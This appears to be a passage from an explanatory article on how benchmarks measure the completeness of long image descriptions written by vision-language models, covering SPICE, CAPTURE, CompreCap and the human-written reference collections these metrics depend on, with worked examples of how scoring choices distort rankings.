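# Benchmarks for the completeness of detailed image descriptions

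## What does it mean for an image description to be complete?

An image description tells a reader what a picture shows. Vision-language models, which are AI systems that take images and text as input and produce text, now write descriptions of a hundred words or more. These cover the objects in a scene, their colours and materials, their positions and any legible writing. Readers who cannot see the picture use such descriptions in its place, and developers use them to train other models, including image generators. A *detailed description* is one that runs to several sentences and is meant to report most of what is visible. A benchmark for completeness consists of a set of images, a list of things that a description of each image should mention, and a rule for scoring a description by how it covers that list.

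Whether an image description is complete depends on its purpose. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) reviewed 314 papers in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* and noted that the usual definition of the task, to describe the visual content of an image in natural language, doesn't specify which content to describe. A description that replaces the picture for a blind reader has to include more than a caption under a news photograph, which the reader can see. Most researchers want descriptions that can replace the image, though they often don't say so, and that is the purpose for which completeness makes sense as a goal.

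### Why short captions cannot score long descriptions

For years researchers tested their models on collections of short captions, of which MSCOCO is the best known. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, paid online workers to write five captions for each photograph. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and leave out unimportant details. In a sample from *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026), MSCOCO captions average 10.0 words, while the human-written descriptions in ImageInWords, a newer collection that aims for exhaustive detail, average 171.2.

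The captions served as references, which are texts, usually written or checked by people, that a metric scores a model's text against. Early metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, borrowed from machine translation and summarisation, counted the n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that the two texts shared. A long description contains many n-grams that a ten-word reference has no room for, whether or not they are true of the image.

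Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, refined the counting. They collected fifty sentences per image and scored a candidate by its similarity to what most people had written. An n-gram weighs more if it recurs in the references for that image, and less if it is common across the whole dataset. The version of CIDEr on the MSCOCO evaluation server, called CIDEr-D, also multiplies the score by a length penalty, which is there to stop people from gaming the metric:

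$$e^{-(l_c - l_s)^2 / 2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = 6,$$

where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference in words. For a candidate of 100 words and a reference of 10, the exponent is $-8100/72 = -112.5$, and the factor is about $10^{-49}$. An excellent hundred-word description and a hundred words of nonsense both score zero.

Today's coverage benchmarks descend directly from *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016), which compares the facts in captions instead of their word sequences. It parses each caption into a scene graph of objects, their attributes, and the directed relations between them. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" becomes six propositions: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and she is on top of it. SPICE then measures how far the candidate's propositions overlap with those of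 the pooled references, allowing for synonyms.

Anderson and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of fifteen systems from a 2015 captioning competition. Systems that people rated as more detailed tended to get lower BLEU and ROUGE scores (correlations of −0.63 for BLEU-4 and −0.55 for ROUGE-L) but higher SPICE scores (+0.46). With so few systems, the SPICE correlation fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

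SPICE still doesn't use the image, so mentioning a real object that no reference writer mentioned lowers a candidate's score just as mentioning an invented one would. Berger and colleagues give an example in which a caption correctly mentions a blanket that none of the references mention, and a reference-based metric gives it a low score. People tend to give such captions middling ratings. When the reference has ten words and the description has 170, nearly everything in the description is missing from the reference. Metrics that compare text and image directly don't need references, but they have another limit. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning*, point out that CLIPScore, the best-known of these metrics, relies on a model that can process only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

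Short reference captions reflect their writers' judgment about what is important, which a long list of everything visible does not. Chen and colleagues found that people are very likely to mention an elephant when an image contains one, but use a word like "bright" inconsistently. A metric built on such captions therefore gives priority to what people consider important, without anyone having to define it.

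### Recall, precision and two kinds of error

Suppose a benchmark lists $m$ items for an image, and a description states $k$ of them correctly. Suppose also that the description makes $n$ claims in all, of which $t$ are true of the image. Then

$$\text{item recall } R = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad \text{precision } P = \frac{t}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Each listed item counts equally. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A description with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55. *Coverage* is a looser term for how much of the listed content a description reports, and benchmarks compute it in different ways.

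These numbers reflect two kinds of error. An *omission* is something visible in the image, or listed in the reference, that the description leaves out. A *hallucination* is something in the description that the image does not show. Under the annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), hallucinations include invented objects, miscounted objects, misread text, wrong attributes and claims that go beyond the visible evidence. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

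Omissions lower recall and hallucinations lower precision, so it is a mistake to infer one from the other. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a description contains a given fact. A "no" shows only that the description omitted the fact, not whether it made false claims. As the paper discusses, counting each "no" as a hallucination would have made wordy models look more truthful merely because they mention more things.

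SPICE could not avoid the reverse confusion, treating a true claim as false because the reference lacks it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) avoids this by checking claims against the image. A claim that goes beyond the reference or contradicts it counts as a hallucination only if the check finds it false. Claims that remain ambiguous after the check are not counted, so the method tends to undercount hallucinations. It counts facts missing from the description separately.

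A description can also address a listed item but get it wrong, for example by calling a red car blue. In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore mark each item in their CAPability benchmark as missed, correct or wrong. If a model addresses 80 of 100 listed items and gets 60 right, its item recall is 0.6 and its precision is 60/80, or 0.75. Its *mention rate*, the share of items it addresses whether correctly or not, is 0.8 (Liu and colleagues call this the hit rate). Precision here covers only the listed items, so inventing a dog unrelated to any of them would not change it.

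### Why no list is complete

All of these formulas assume a list of facts. The ideal list would hold every fact in the image, and recall against it would measure completeness in the full sense. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain formally why no one can have such a list, as groundwork for a training reward. An image $x$ gives rise to a set of describable facts $\mathcal{F}(x)$, consisting of objects, attributes, events and relations. A description $y$ expresses a set of facts $\Phi(y)$, which divides into correct facts $C$ and errors $E$. Correctness requires $E$ to be empty, and completeness requires $C$ to cover as much of $\mathcal{F}(x)$ as possible. Because language can carry only part of what an image contains, describing an image is a form of lossy extraction.

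The natural measure of completeness would be $|C|/|\mathcal{F}(x)|$. But the set $\mathcal{F}(x)$, in the words of the VCap paper, is "neither directly observable nor exhaustively enumerable in practice". What a benchmark can compute is the share of some chosen list $L$ that the description covers:

$$\frac{|C \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

This would be a fair estimate of the ideal measure if $L$ were a random sample of all the facts. The mathematical analysis in VCap assumes that the facts in a reference are such a sample, and that all facts are interchangeable. This keeps the algebra tractable, but it is hard to believe of any list that people write. Someone describing a street with an accident in it will mention the accident long before the awnings. VCap's introduction also refers to covering the "important visual content", but if facts are interchangeable, none is more important than another.

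Liu and colleagues tried to get closer to a random sample. They gave up on listing everything in an image because one can divide object categories with "almost infinite granularity". For example, a car can also be listed as a door, a handle and a scratch on the handle. For object categories, they had three vision-language models list what they saw in each image, merged the lists and drew one object at random. They rely on the draws averaging out over nearly a thousand images for each aspect of description they test. This keeps a human annotator's preferences out of the selection, but it does not produce a random sample of $\mathcal{F}(x)$ because an object that all three models overlooked can never be drawn.

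A recall of 0.6 means the description mentions 60% of the items on a list that a person or model drew up. Whether the description is good depends on which items it leaves out.

### Three true descriptions of one street

An invented example makes this concrete. A photograph shows a street, and a benchmark lists ten facts about it:

1. A cyclist lies on the road.
2. A dented car stands beside him.
3. A woman kneels by him.
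4. There is a red traffic light.
5. There is a sign reading BAKERY.
6. There is a striped awning.
7. There are three parked cars.
8. The asphalt is wet.
9. There is a tree.
10. The sky is overcast.

Three models describe the photograph. Real detailed descriptions run much longer, but these are enough to show the problem.

**Description A:** "A cyclist lies on the road. A dented car stands beside him and a woman kneels by him. The traffic light is red and the asphalt is wet."

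**Description B:** "The sky is overcast and the asphalt is wet. The traffic light is red. There is a sign reading BAKERY, a striped awning, a tree and three parked cars."

**Description C:** "The traffic light is red and the asphalt is wet. A dented car and a kneeling woman are close beside a cyclist lying on the road."

Every claim in all three is true, so precision is 1 throughout and nobody has hallucinated anything.

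| Description | Facts stated | Item recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

B scores clearly higher, yet a person who relied on it would never learn that there had been an accident. The score is calculated correctly, since B reports more of the list and the cyclist counts for one tenth of the score, the same as the awning. B might even be preferable for some purposes, such as a search engine that helps people find pictures of bakeries, but it is a poor replacement for the photograph. Human rating schemes can capture this difference. *AGIC* (2025), a paper on a captioning method, lists completeness and relevancy as separate criteria and defines relevancy by how pertinent and salient the information is to the image's primary content.

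B's lead also depends on how finely the list's author divided the scene into facts. Fact 2 contains at least three propositions of the kind SPICE extracts: there is a car, it is dented, and it stands beside the man. If the author had listed these separately and left the other facts whole, the list would have twelve items, and A and B would tie at 7/12. If the author had also split fact 3 into three (there is a woman, she kneels, she is by the man), A would lead by 9/14 to 7/14, with both descriptions unchanged. Flat counting therefore still weights each part of the scene by the number of facts the author divides it into.

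Doing without a list would not settle the matter either. Jain and colleagues suggest treating a description as a noisy channel and asking how much it narrows down which image it came from. In their notation, the information that a description $\hat{y}$ carries about an image $v$ is

$$I(v;\hat{y}) = H(v) - H(v \mid \hat{y}),$$

where $H(v)$ is the uncertainty about the image beforehand and $H(v \mid \hat{y})$ is what remains after reading. They concede that this is difficult to maximise directly. Even if it were easy, a detail would earn its place by telling this image apart from others, and a bakery sign may do that about as well as a man on the ground.

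Comparing A with B raises the question of which items should count most. A benchmark could weight the items by importance, or set the score to zero when an essential fact is missing. Either change could put A ahead of B.

Neither would separate A from C. Both state the same five facts, but A opens with the cyclist, while C opens with the traffic light and mentions him only in a subordinate clause at the end. Someone who skims C, or stops after its first sentence, misses him. The two descriptions differ in *emphasis*, the prominence a description gives an item through order, space and wording. Any metric that first turns a description into a set of facts, as SPICE and the notation $\Phi(y)$ do, discards emphasis before scoring. A set has no order, so A and C receive equal scores whatever the weights. Anderson and colleagues set aside a related issue, figure-ground relationships (roughly, what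 a sentence puts in front and what it treats as background), though they called them "almost certainly relevant to caption quality".

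## Who writes the reference descriptions, and what do they leave out?

The ten facts about the street accident are invented, but real benchmarks usually take their items from reference descriptions. Most of these were written by paid annotators following instructions about what to include. Anything an annotator left out of a description is also missing from every list drawn from it. Five large collections of detailed descriptions by people matter most here: Localized Narratives, Densely Captioned Images (DCI), DOCCI, ImageInWords and PixMo-Cap. People asked to describe a picture tend to stop after a sentence or two, so researchers found different ways to get longer descriptions for these collections.

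### Getting people to say more

Localized Narratives, the oldest of the five, relies on speech. In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives*, Pont-Tuset, Uijlings and colleagues (2019) had 156 professional annotators describe images aloud while moving the mouse over whatever they were talking about. The annotators then typed out their own recordings. Software aligned the typed text with an automatic transcript, which linked each word to a stretch of the mouse's path. The instructions were short and didn't specify an order for describing things. Annotators were to concentrate on concrete objects such as a cow, grass or the sky, state how objects relate, mention attributes "if relevant", and leave out anything they couldn't see, such as the feelings an image evokes.

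Pont-Tuset and colleagues discarded every description whose typed text differed too much from the automatic transcript, 23.5% of the total. They also checked all 1,582 nouns and verbs in a sample of 100 of the remaining descriptions and found 98.0% correct. These checks can reveal mistakes in a description, but not things the annotator never mentioned.

The annotators spent an average of 40 seconds per image speaking and 104 seconds typing. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) used software for the typing. They built PixMo-Cap to train Molmo, a family of open vision-language models, and wanted no text from other companies' models in it. They found that people who type long descriptions write about a few salient things, take a long time, and can paste in a commercial model's answer. So they had their own annotators speak for at least 60 seconds, later 90, and the recordings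 also served as proof that a person had described the image. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a language model that cannot process images merged the transcripts of several speakers, or tidied a single one, into a finished text.

Seven questions guided the speakers, in this order: what the image is at first glance, what objects it contains and how many, what any text says, where the objects are, what subtle details are noticeable, what is in the background, and what the style and colour are.

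For DCI, Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens*, divided each image into parts instead. They used the Segment Anything Model, which outlines the objects in an image, to propose regions, and they nested smaller regions inside larger ones. Workers who had passed a qualification first wrote a short caption for the whole image. They then labelled and described the regions one at a time from the innermost outwards, so that a window came before its building. They could mark a region as "uninteresting" and give only a label. Finally, they wrote an overall description that related the parts to each other.

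*Dense Captioning with Joint Inference and Visual Context* had already argued in 2016 that descriptions of regions are "less affected by annotator preference" than descriptions of whole images. That is plausible for the details inside a region, but a person or a model still has to choose the regions. In DCI, the segmentation model does most of the choosing, and the researchers removed regions that were too small. Urbanek and colleagues don't expect the regions to cover everything a person could recognise in an image.

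Jason Baldridge, one of the researchers behind *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024), took its photographs with his family, and he arranged or framed many of them to expose the weaknesses of image generators, such as counting and spatial relationships. The collection includes groups of very similar pictures, so a description has to be specific to single one out. The annotators noted the key features, turned the notes into a draft, and then added colours, textures and relationships. Their guidelines covered objects, attributes, positions, written text, counts up to about twenty, background knowledge, the scene, the camera's view and the lighting, with the important information to come first, as in a newspaper article. For many images Baldridge also told the annotators what was interesting about the photograph, so the descriptions partly reflect his priorities.

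Onoe and colleagues checked for errors and omissions separately. To find errors, they used a visual question-answering model to estimate how likely each statement was to be true, then reviewed the doubtful ones. To find omissions, they inspected the shortest tenth of the descriptions, because short texts often lack key details. Length is a crude measure of completeness, since a long text can also miss the main point.

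Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *ImageInWords*, gave annotators a draft to improve. An object detector and a vision-language model proposed objects and described each one. Annotators corrected this list, decided which objects were salient, and added detail to the descriptions. Another annotator then combined these with a model-written caption to describe the whole image. Others revised the result in turn, with instructions to add detail and remove only obvious errors. Annotators were told to begin with a one-sentence summary and then describe the objects in order of saliency. They were also told to leave out what a reader would assume anyway, such as a car having four doors, unless one door is a different colour from the rest.

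| Collection | Images | Average length | Order the instructions ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized Narratives | 848,749 | 36.5 words | None |
| DCI | 7,805 | 1,111 words over all regions, about 145 in the overall text | Short caption, regions from the innermost outwards, then the whole |
| DOCCI | 14,847 | 135.9 words | Important information first |
| ImageInWords | 9,018 | 217.2 tokens | Summary, then objects by saliency |
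| PixMo-Cap | 712,000 | 196 words | Seven questions, starting with the first impression |

### Which collections benchmarks still use

*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a newer metric, compares the references behind current benchmarks by their length and by the number of objects, attributes and relations they contain. DCI references average 133 words and 71 of these elements, DOCCI references 122 and 66, and ImageInWords references 193 and 113. The DCI figure must refer to the overall text alone, without the region descriptions. Garg and colleagues also used only the overall text, because joining up the region descriptions produces filler and repetition. Word counts vary with the sample and the method of counting, so the ImageInWords figure is 171 words in one sample, 193 in another and 217 tokens by its creators' own count.

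All three collections have a little over one element for every two words, so a longer reference has a longer list of elements. The same number of matched elements therefore gives different recall on different benchmarks. If a description states sixty elements, all of them in the reference, its recall is 60/66, or 0.91, against an average DOCCI reference and 60/113, or 0.53, against an average ImageInWords reference.

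For ordinary photographs, benchmarks from 2025 still rely on the two collections from 2024, ImageInWords and DOCCI. According to Ananthram and colleagues, DeCapBench takes its references from ImageInWords, and CapArena, which collects human judgments of model descriptions, builds on DOCCI. *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (2025) generated its descriptions with a model fine-tuned on DOCCI, and in 2026 Jain and colleagues drew their sample of long human descriptions from ImageInWords. Newer collections cover a wider range of material. DOCENT pairs 1,750 artworks with descriptions by experts, and *DenseAnnotate* (2025) uses spoken description for 3D scenes as well as images.

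### What a missing detail does to the score

Like SPICE, the PoSh metric penalises true details that the reference lacks, because it counts any element of the model's description that is missing from the reference as a mistake.

Suppose a second careful annotator describes the street photograph. Like the first, she records the cyclist, the dented car, the kneeling woman, the red light and the wet asphalt. But instead of the bakery sign, the awning, the parked cars, the tree and the sky, she lists five more details of the accident, such as a bent wheel and a broken headlight. Her list also has ten facts, all true.

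Description A, which reports the accident, has an item recall of 0.5 on either list. Description B, which leaves the accident out, falls from 0.7 on the first list to 0.2 on the second. The ranking of A and B reverses because a different person wrote the reference. If the second list is also used to measure precision, B's precision falls from 1 to 0.29, because only two of its seven claims appear there. The bakery sign then counts as an error, although it is visible in the photograph.

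Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that they use one reference per image and that the choice of reference affects the scores. Averaging over thousands of images evens out accidental choices, but not choices that the instructions impose on every annotator. If a model routinely mentions a car's four doors, references written under the ImageInWords guidelines will not support that detail, however many images the benchmark contains.

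Ananthram and colleagues still prefer references, for two reasons. First, a reference written for a particular use records what belongs in a description for that use. The references in DOCENT, for example, follow a museum's guidelines for making art accessible. Second, a metric that works without references may share components with the models it scores, so both can fail in the same way. The first reason holds only when the reference and the benchmark have the same purpose. DOCCI's photographs and texts were meant largely to test image generators, and a text that lets a machine rebuild a picture may include much that a blind reader doesn't need.

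### Do two annotators choose the same details?

The direct way to find out what reference descriptions leave out is to have several people describe the same image independently and count the facts their descriptions share. The published agreement figures are high, but they measure other things.

Onoe and colleagues showed annotators a DOCCI description with five similar photographs and asked which one it described. Three annotators per description chose correctly 97.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.98 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). This shows that the descriptions are specific, but not that they are complete, because two descriptions with few details in common could both identify the right photograph.

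Garg and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 between rounds of annotation. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements that two sets share, here runs of words, divided by the number of distinct elements in the two combined. But the second annotator was editing the first one's text, with instructions to keep nearly all of it, and that alone produces a high figure. The two lists for the street scene share five facts out of fifteen, a similarity of 0.33. If the second annotator had instead revised the first list by adding the five facts that only she had listed, the two versions would share ten out of fifteen, or 0.67, although the two people would still disagree just as much about what is worth recording. Garg and colleagues chose successive revision partly because, they write, three annotators working in parallel would produce competing texts, each with its own perspective and weaknesses.

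To compare completeness with earlier collections, ImageInWords had annotators describe 112 DCI images and 100 DOCCI images again under its own guidelines, then asked raters which text better covered the key information. Raters preferred the new description to DCI's in 71% of cases and the old one in 10%. For DOCCI, the figures were 52% and 10%, with no preference in the rest. Annotators following a different procedure therefore often produced a text that raters found more complete. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same team wrote the guidelines and set the criteria for the comparison, and its texts were longer.

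An experiment on Localized Narratives comes closer to measuring how an annotator's choices affect a score. Pont-Tuset and colleagues observe that in ordinary captioning "it is unclear what image parts should be described and in which order". They trained one model to describe images from the picture alone and another that also received the annotator's mouse path, then compared each output with what that annotator had said. On an F1 score that counts shared words and ignores their order, the model scored 0.479 with the picture alone, 0.493 when also given the locations of detected objects and the length of the annotator's speech but not the path, and 0.607 with the path. On a measure that accounts for word order, the path raised the score from 0.317 to 0.483.

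Most of the gain therefore came from knowing where and when this particular person had pointed. Some of it came from the path drawing the model's attention to objects it would otherwise have failed to recognise. Even so, a model without the path loses points partly because it fails to guess what one person chose to describe. Localized Narratives could also be used for the direct test, because five people described each of 5,000 images.

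### Does the main subject still come first?

Three of the five sets of instructions prioritize some content over the rest. DOCCI's instructions call for important information early, and PixMo-Cap's questions begin with the first impression and reach the background sixth. The ImageInWords guidelines are the most explicit, defining salient objects as those "without which the image would lose its context and meaning". In their coffee shop example, two people talking in the foreground each get their own description, while three blurred figures at the back are treated as a single item. DCI's workers start with a summary, but the nesting of the regions then determines the order.

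The instructions seem to work. When Garg and colleagues asked raters which description's opening lines made the better summary, they preferred the new descriptions to DCI's by 94% to 3% and to DOCCI's by 84% to 5%. The purpose was partly practical. Many models cut off long inputs, so the opening should contain what matters most.

This ordering, like the order of a model's description, has no effect once a benchmark turns the text into a list and scores each item equally. The PoSh metric records which words in the reference each element came from, so it could give the opening sentence more weight, but its overall scores are plain averages. Ananthram and colleagues note that weights would fit naturally here, but they leave them out because they want to show that one version of the metric works on different datasets.

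The number of facts still slightly reflects the annotators' priorities, because they describe salient objects more fully. But it also depends on how intricate an object is. One ImageInWords description of a fountain in Vienna has many sentences about its basins and stonework, down to the "uneven and wavering mortar joints", but only part of the opening sentence is about the three people sitting on the rim. That may be right for a picture of a fountain. In the street photograph, however, the man lying on the road may add only one fact to the count, while a shop front with an elaborate awning could easily add ten.

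### References written by models

Writing references by hand is slow, and some benchmarks, including DetailCaps, have models write them. Ananthram and colleagues count an average of 154 words and 95 elements per DetailCaps reference, which makes these references slightly denser than those in DCI, DOCCI or ImageInWords.

Some reference descriptions are partly human-written and partly model-written. The language model that writes up PixMo-Cap's transcripts never sees the image, so it can garble what a speaker said but can't select details from the picture itself. In ImageInWords, a vision-language model writes the first draft, and Garg and colleagues concede that even the best draft may steer annotators towards certain objects or phrases. They also retrained the drafting model on the annotators' texts after every thousand or so images. Its drafts grew from about 15 words to more than 150, so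 later annotators started from much more machine-written text than earlier ones.

Having people check a model's text helps more with hallucinations than with omissions, because checkers can compare each claim with the image, but nothing in the text points to a missing detail. ImageInWords counters this by telling annotators to add details. If they only checked whether each statement was true, all the omissions would remain.

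Gaps in a reference description can favour the model that wrote it. Suppose that model tends to describe light and atmosphere but omit small signs. Another model from the same family probably does the same, so its descriptions will match the reference well. A competing model that includes the word BAKERY from the sign above a shop gets no credit for it, or loses precision. We can infer from this which way the bias would run, but not how large it is.

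Descriptions written by a model can be about as good for training as human-derived ones. Deitke and colleagues trained the same model on PixMo-Cap's human-derived descriptions and on descriptions of the same images by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human data gave a slightly higher score on their own F1 measure for descriptions (54.1 against 52.9), and the GPT-4o data gave a slightly higher average on eleven other benchmarks (77.5 against 76.9). In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's text 55% of the time, excluding ties. But a reference also has to be independent of the models it will judge, and good writing doesn't ensure that.

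When these collections appeared, human references were clearly more complete than model descriptions. Raters found DOCCI's texts more detailed than those of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 89% of comparisons, and they judged ImageInWords more comprehensive than GPT-4V by 48% to 13%. Models have improved greatly since then, but the references have not changed. If a current model describes details that the annotator missed, a metric that treats the reference as complete will lower the model's score for including them.

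## How do scene-graph metrics count objects, attributes and relations?

Three notable metrics adapt SPICE's comparison of scene graphs to long descriptions. CAPTURE parses the description and a reference text, then matches the words it finds. CompreCap starts from scene graphs that people made while looking at the image. PoSh also parses both texts, but uses a language model to check each element in context. The metrics differ most in how they treat attributes attached to the wrong object and objects that the description leaves out.

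### CAPTURE: matching the words of two parsed texts

*Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CAPTURE metric and a test collection, DetailCaps. CAPTURE uses Factual, a language model that converts a sentence into objects, attributes and relations. Because Factual was trained on short captions, CAPTURE splits a description into sentences and parses them one at a time. It then reduces each word to its dictionary form, removes duplicates and merges the results.

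Removing duplicates also merges distinct objects that share a name. The street photograph contains a dented car and three parked cars, but the merged reference would have only one entry for "car". Description A matches that entry through the dented car, and Description B matches it through the parked cars, although B never mentions the dented one.

The parser also returns nouns such as "foreground" and "background", which don't name anything visible. CAPTURE filters these out with a list of 317 words. Dong and colleagues compiled the list by collecting nouns that Factual extracted from a large set of descriptions but a general language model did not. People then judged the most frequent ones. In tests on model descriptions, the filter discarded 28% of the object phrases.

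Matching has three stages. The first matches identical phrases, and the second matches phrases that share a synonym in WordNet, a lexical database. Both kinds of match earn full credit. In the third stage, another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each remaining phrase into a vector, and the similarity between vectors gives partial credit below 1. This helps when two writers choose different words for the same thing. But each remaining phrase is scored by its highest similarity, however low. If a description omits the awning and mentions a lamp post that the reference lacks, the slight similarity between the two phrases still adds to the score.

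CAPTURE computes precision, recall and F1 for each type of element and combines the three F1 scores in the ratio 5:5:2:

$$\text{CAPTURE} = \frac{5\,F_1^{\text{objects}} + 5\,F_1^{\text{attributes}} + 2\,F_1^{\text{relations}}}{12}.$$

Dong and colleagues defend these weights by comparing the scores with quality ratings of several descriptions of each image. The average rank correlation was 0.593 with the chosen weights, 0.582 with relations left out and 0.586 with all three types weighted equally. These small differences are weak evidence for the chosen weights. Either the raters cared little about relations, or CAPTURE matches relations too poorly for the scores to reflect their importance to the raters.

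DetailCaps has two parts. In the first, people corrected GPT-4V's descriptions of 100 images, removing hallucinations and adding what was missing. In the second, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the reference descriptions for another 4,870 images, with no human correction. Twelve open models scored between 49.7 and 62.4 out of 100 on the second part.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved on its predecessor, LLaVA-1.5-7B, through higher recall. Averaged over both parts, recall rose from 43.6% to 57.2%, while precision stayed at 64.9%. The newer model's descriptions covered more of the reference without containing a larger share of unsupported claims. Some of that gain may reflect a resemblance to GPT-4V's writing, because LLaVA-NeXT had trained on descriptions by GPT-4V, which also wrote or drafted many of the references.

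*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on training models to write longer descriptions, still uses CAPTURE as a main measure. It notes that CAPTURE reflects how accurate and complete a description is, but not how well-formed it is.

### Attributes attached to the wrong object

CAPTURE's main weakness is that it matches attributes without checking which objects they belong to. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with the reference "A blue refrigerator is next to a white cabinet". Compare a true and a false description:

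- "There are a blue refrigerator and a white cabinet."
- "There are a white refrigerator and a blue cabinet."

Suppose an image shows a blue refrigerator and a white cabinet, but a description mentions a white refrigerator and a blue cabinet. A metric that compares the lists of objects and attributes separately would find a perfect match on each, although the description gets both colours wrong. Such a metric lacks *attribute binding*, which means keeping each attribute with its object.

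Lu and colleagues built fifty pairs of true and false descriptions, making the false ones by shuffling attributes or reversing relations. For example, a woman in front of a panda became a panda in front of a woman. The DetailCaps method gave the true descriptions an average F1 of 83.15 and the false ones 82.83. Llama 3, an open language model used as a judge, scored them 4.75 and 1.98 out of 5.

Real descriptions contain the same error, though artificial swaps may exaggerate how often it matters. Ananthram and colleagues show a painting in which a man on the right pours water. One model's description places him correctly, while another's says the central figure is pouring. CAPTURE scores the second description higher. Ananthram and colleagues make the same criticism of SPICE, although SPICE's propositions, such as that the girl is young, do name the object.

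Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *SC-Captioner*, repaired the attribute score while developing a method for training models to correct their own descriptions. For each object $o_i$ in the reference, their metric finds the most similar object $o'_j$ in the description and compares only the attributes of those two. Attribute recall is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i s(o_i, o'_j)\,\sum_m \max_n s(a_{im}, a'_{jn})}{\sum_i s(o_i, o'_j)\; n_i},$$

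where $s$ is the similarity of two phrases, $a_{im}$ are the $n_i$ attributes of the reference object, and $a'_{jn}$ are those of its partner in the description. Suppose the similarity between "blue" and "white" is 0.6. The description with the colours swapped now has a recall of 0.6 instead of 1.

However, the formula penalizes omissions only lightly, because the object similarity also appears in the denominator. Suppose a description mentions only a blue refrigerator, and "cabinet" and "refrigerator" have a similarity of 0.4. The missing cabinet then counts for only 0.4 of an object, and recall is $(1 + 0.4 \times 0.6)/(1 + 0.4) = 0.89$. Mentioning the cabinet in the wrong colour would give 0.8. Leaving an object out therefore lowers the attribute score less than misdescribing it, although the omission does lower the separate object score.

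Zhang and colleagues made two further changes. They had GPT-4o list extra objects and attributes for each image, had people check the objects, and used the longer lists to calculate precision, so that descriptions were not penalised for true details missing from the reference. Instead of matching relations, they gave a language model only the description and asked it five questions about relations per image. On 500 DOCCI images, descriptions by the open model Qwen2-VL-7B had a recall of 56.8% for objects and 43.3% for attributes, and the language model answered only 17.6% of the relation questions correctly. The three figures come from different procedures, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the order is plausible because a description can name two things without stating how they relate.

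### CompreCap: scene graphs drawn up from the image

Lu and colleagues had people annotate images directly for CompreCap, a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. They took photographs from MSCOCO and compiled a vocabulary of common objects from several existing datasets. Annotators outlined every object in each photograph that belonged to the vocabulary, and the researchers kept only images in which the outlines covered at least 95% of the area. CompreCap contains 560 images and 412 object categories, with an average of 6.3 objects and 8.8 relations per image.

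Annotators described each object's visible attributes, such as shape, size, colour and texture, and recorded the significant relations between objects. Each relation has a direction, such as from the batter to the bat he is holding. In one baseball picture, the batter's attribute description covers his stance, uniform, helmet and glove, while the grass is described only as green. Each still counts as one object in the attribute score, so a longer description doesn't give an object more weight.

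To score a model's description, CompreCap extracts the nouns and computes a matrix $S$ of similarities between these $n$ nouns and the $m$ annotated categories. A noun and a category match only if each is the other's best partner:

$$S'_{ij} = \begin{cases} S_{ij} & \text{if } S_{ij} \text{ is the largest value in its row and its column,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad S_{\text{object}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j} S'_{ij}.$$

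Lu and colleagues write the denominator as $|S'|$, which must mean the number of categories if the result is a coverage. Unlike item recall, this measure gives partial credit for inexact matches. The formula sets no minimum similarity, so an unrelated noun can occasionally count as a weak match for an object that the description never mentions.

Scene-graph metrics score attributes and relations with a *language judge*, a language model that decides whether a description contains a given fact. For each matched object, CompreCap collects every sentence that mentions it and asks Llama 3 to rate, from 0 to 5, how well they express the annotated attributes. For a relation, it uses sentences that mention all the objects involved. The judge is better suited to these small tasks than to rating a whole description. When Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 a complete reference and asked for one overall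 score, it ranked human-written descriptions below those of seven of the ten models.

The unified score scales all three results to 0–100 and weights objects at 25%, attributes at 35% and relations at 40%. Relations count most because Lu and colleagues consider them hardest to describe. Difficulty is not the same as importance to a reader, and CAPTURE gives relations the least weight.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Object coverage (%) | Attributes (0–5) | Relations (0–5) | S-Cov (%) | Unified score |
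|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 56.2 | 1.89 | 2.53 | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| MiniGPT4-v2 | 56.7 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 43.8 | 50.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-13B | 67.9 | 2.40 | 2.69 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-llama3-8B | 70.2 | 2.48 | 2.72 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
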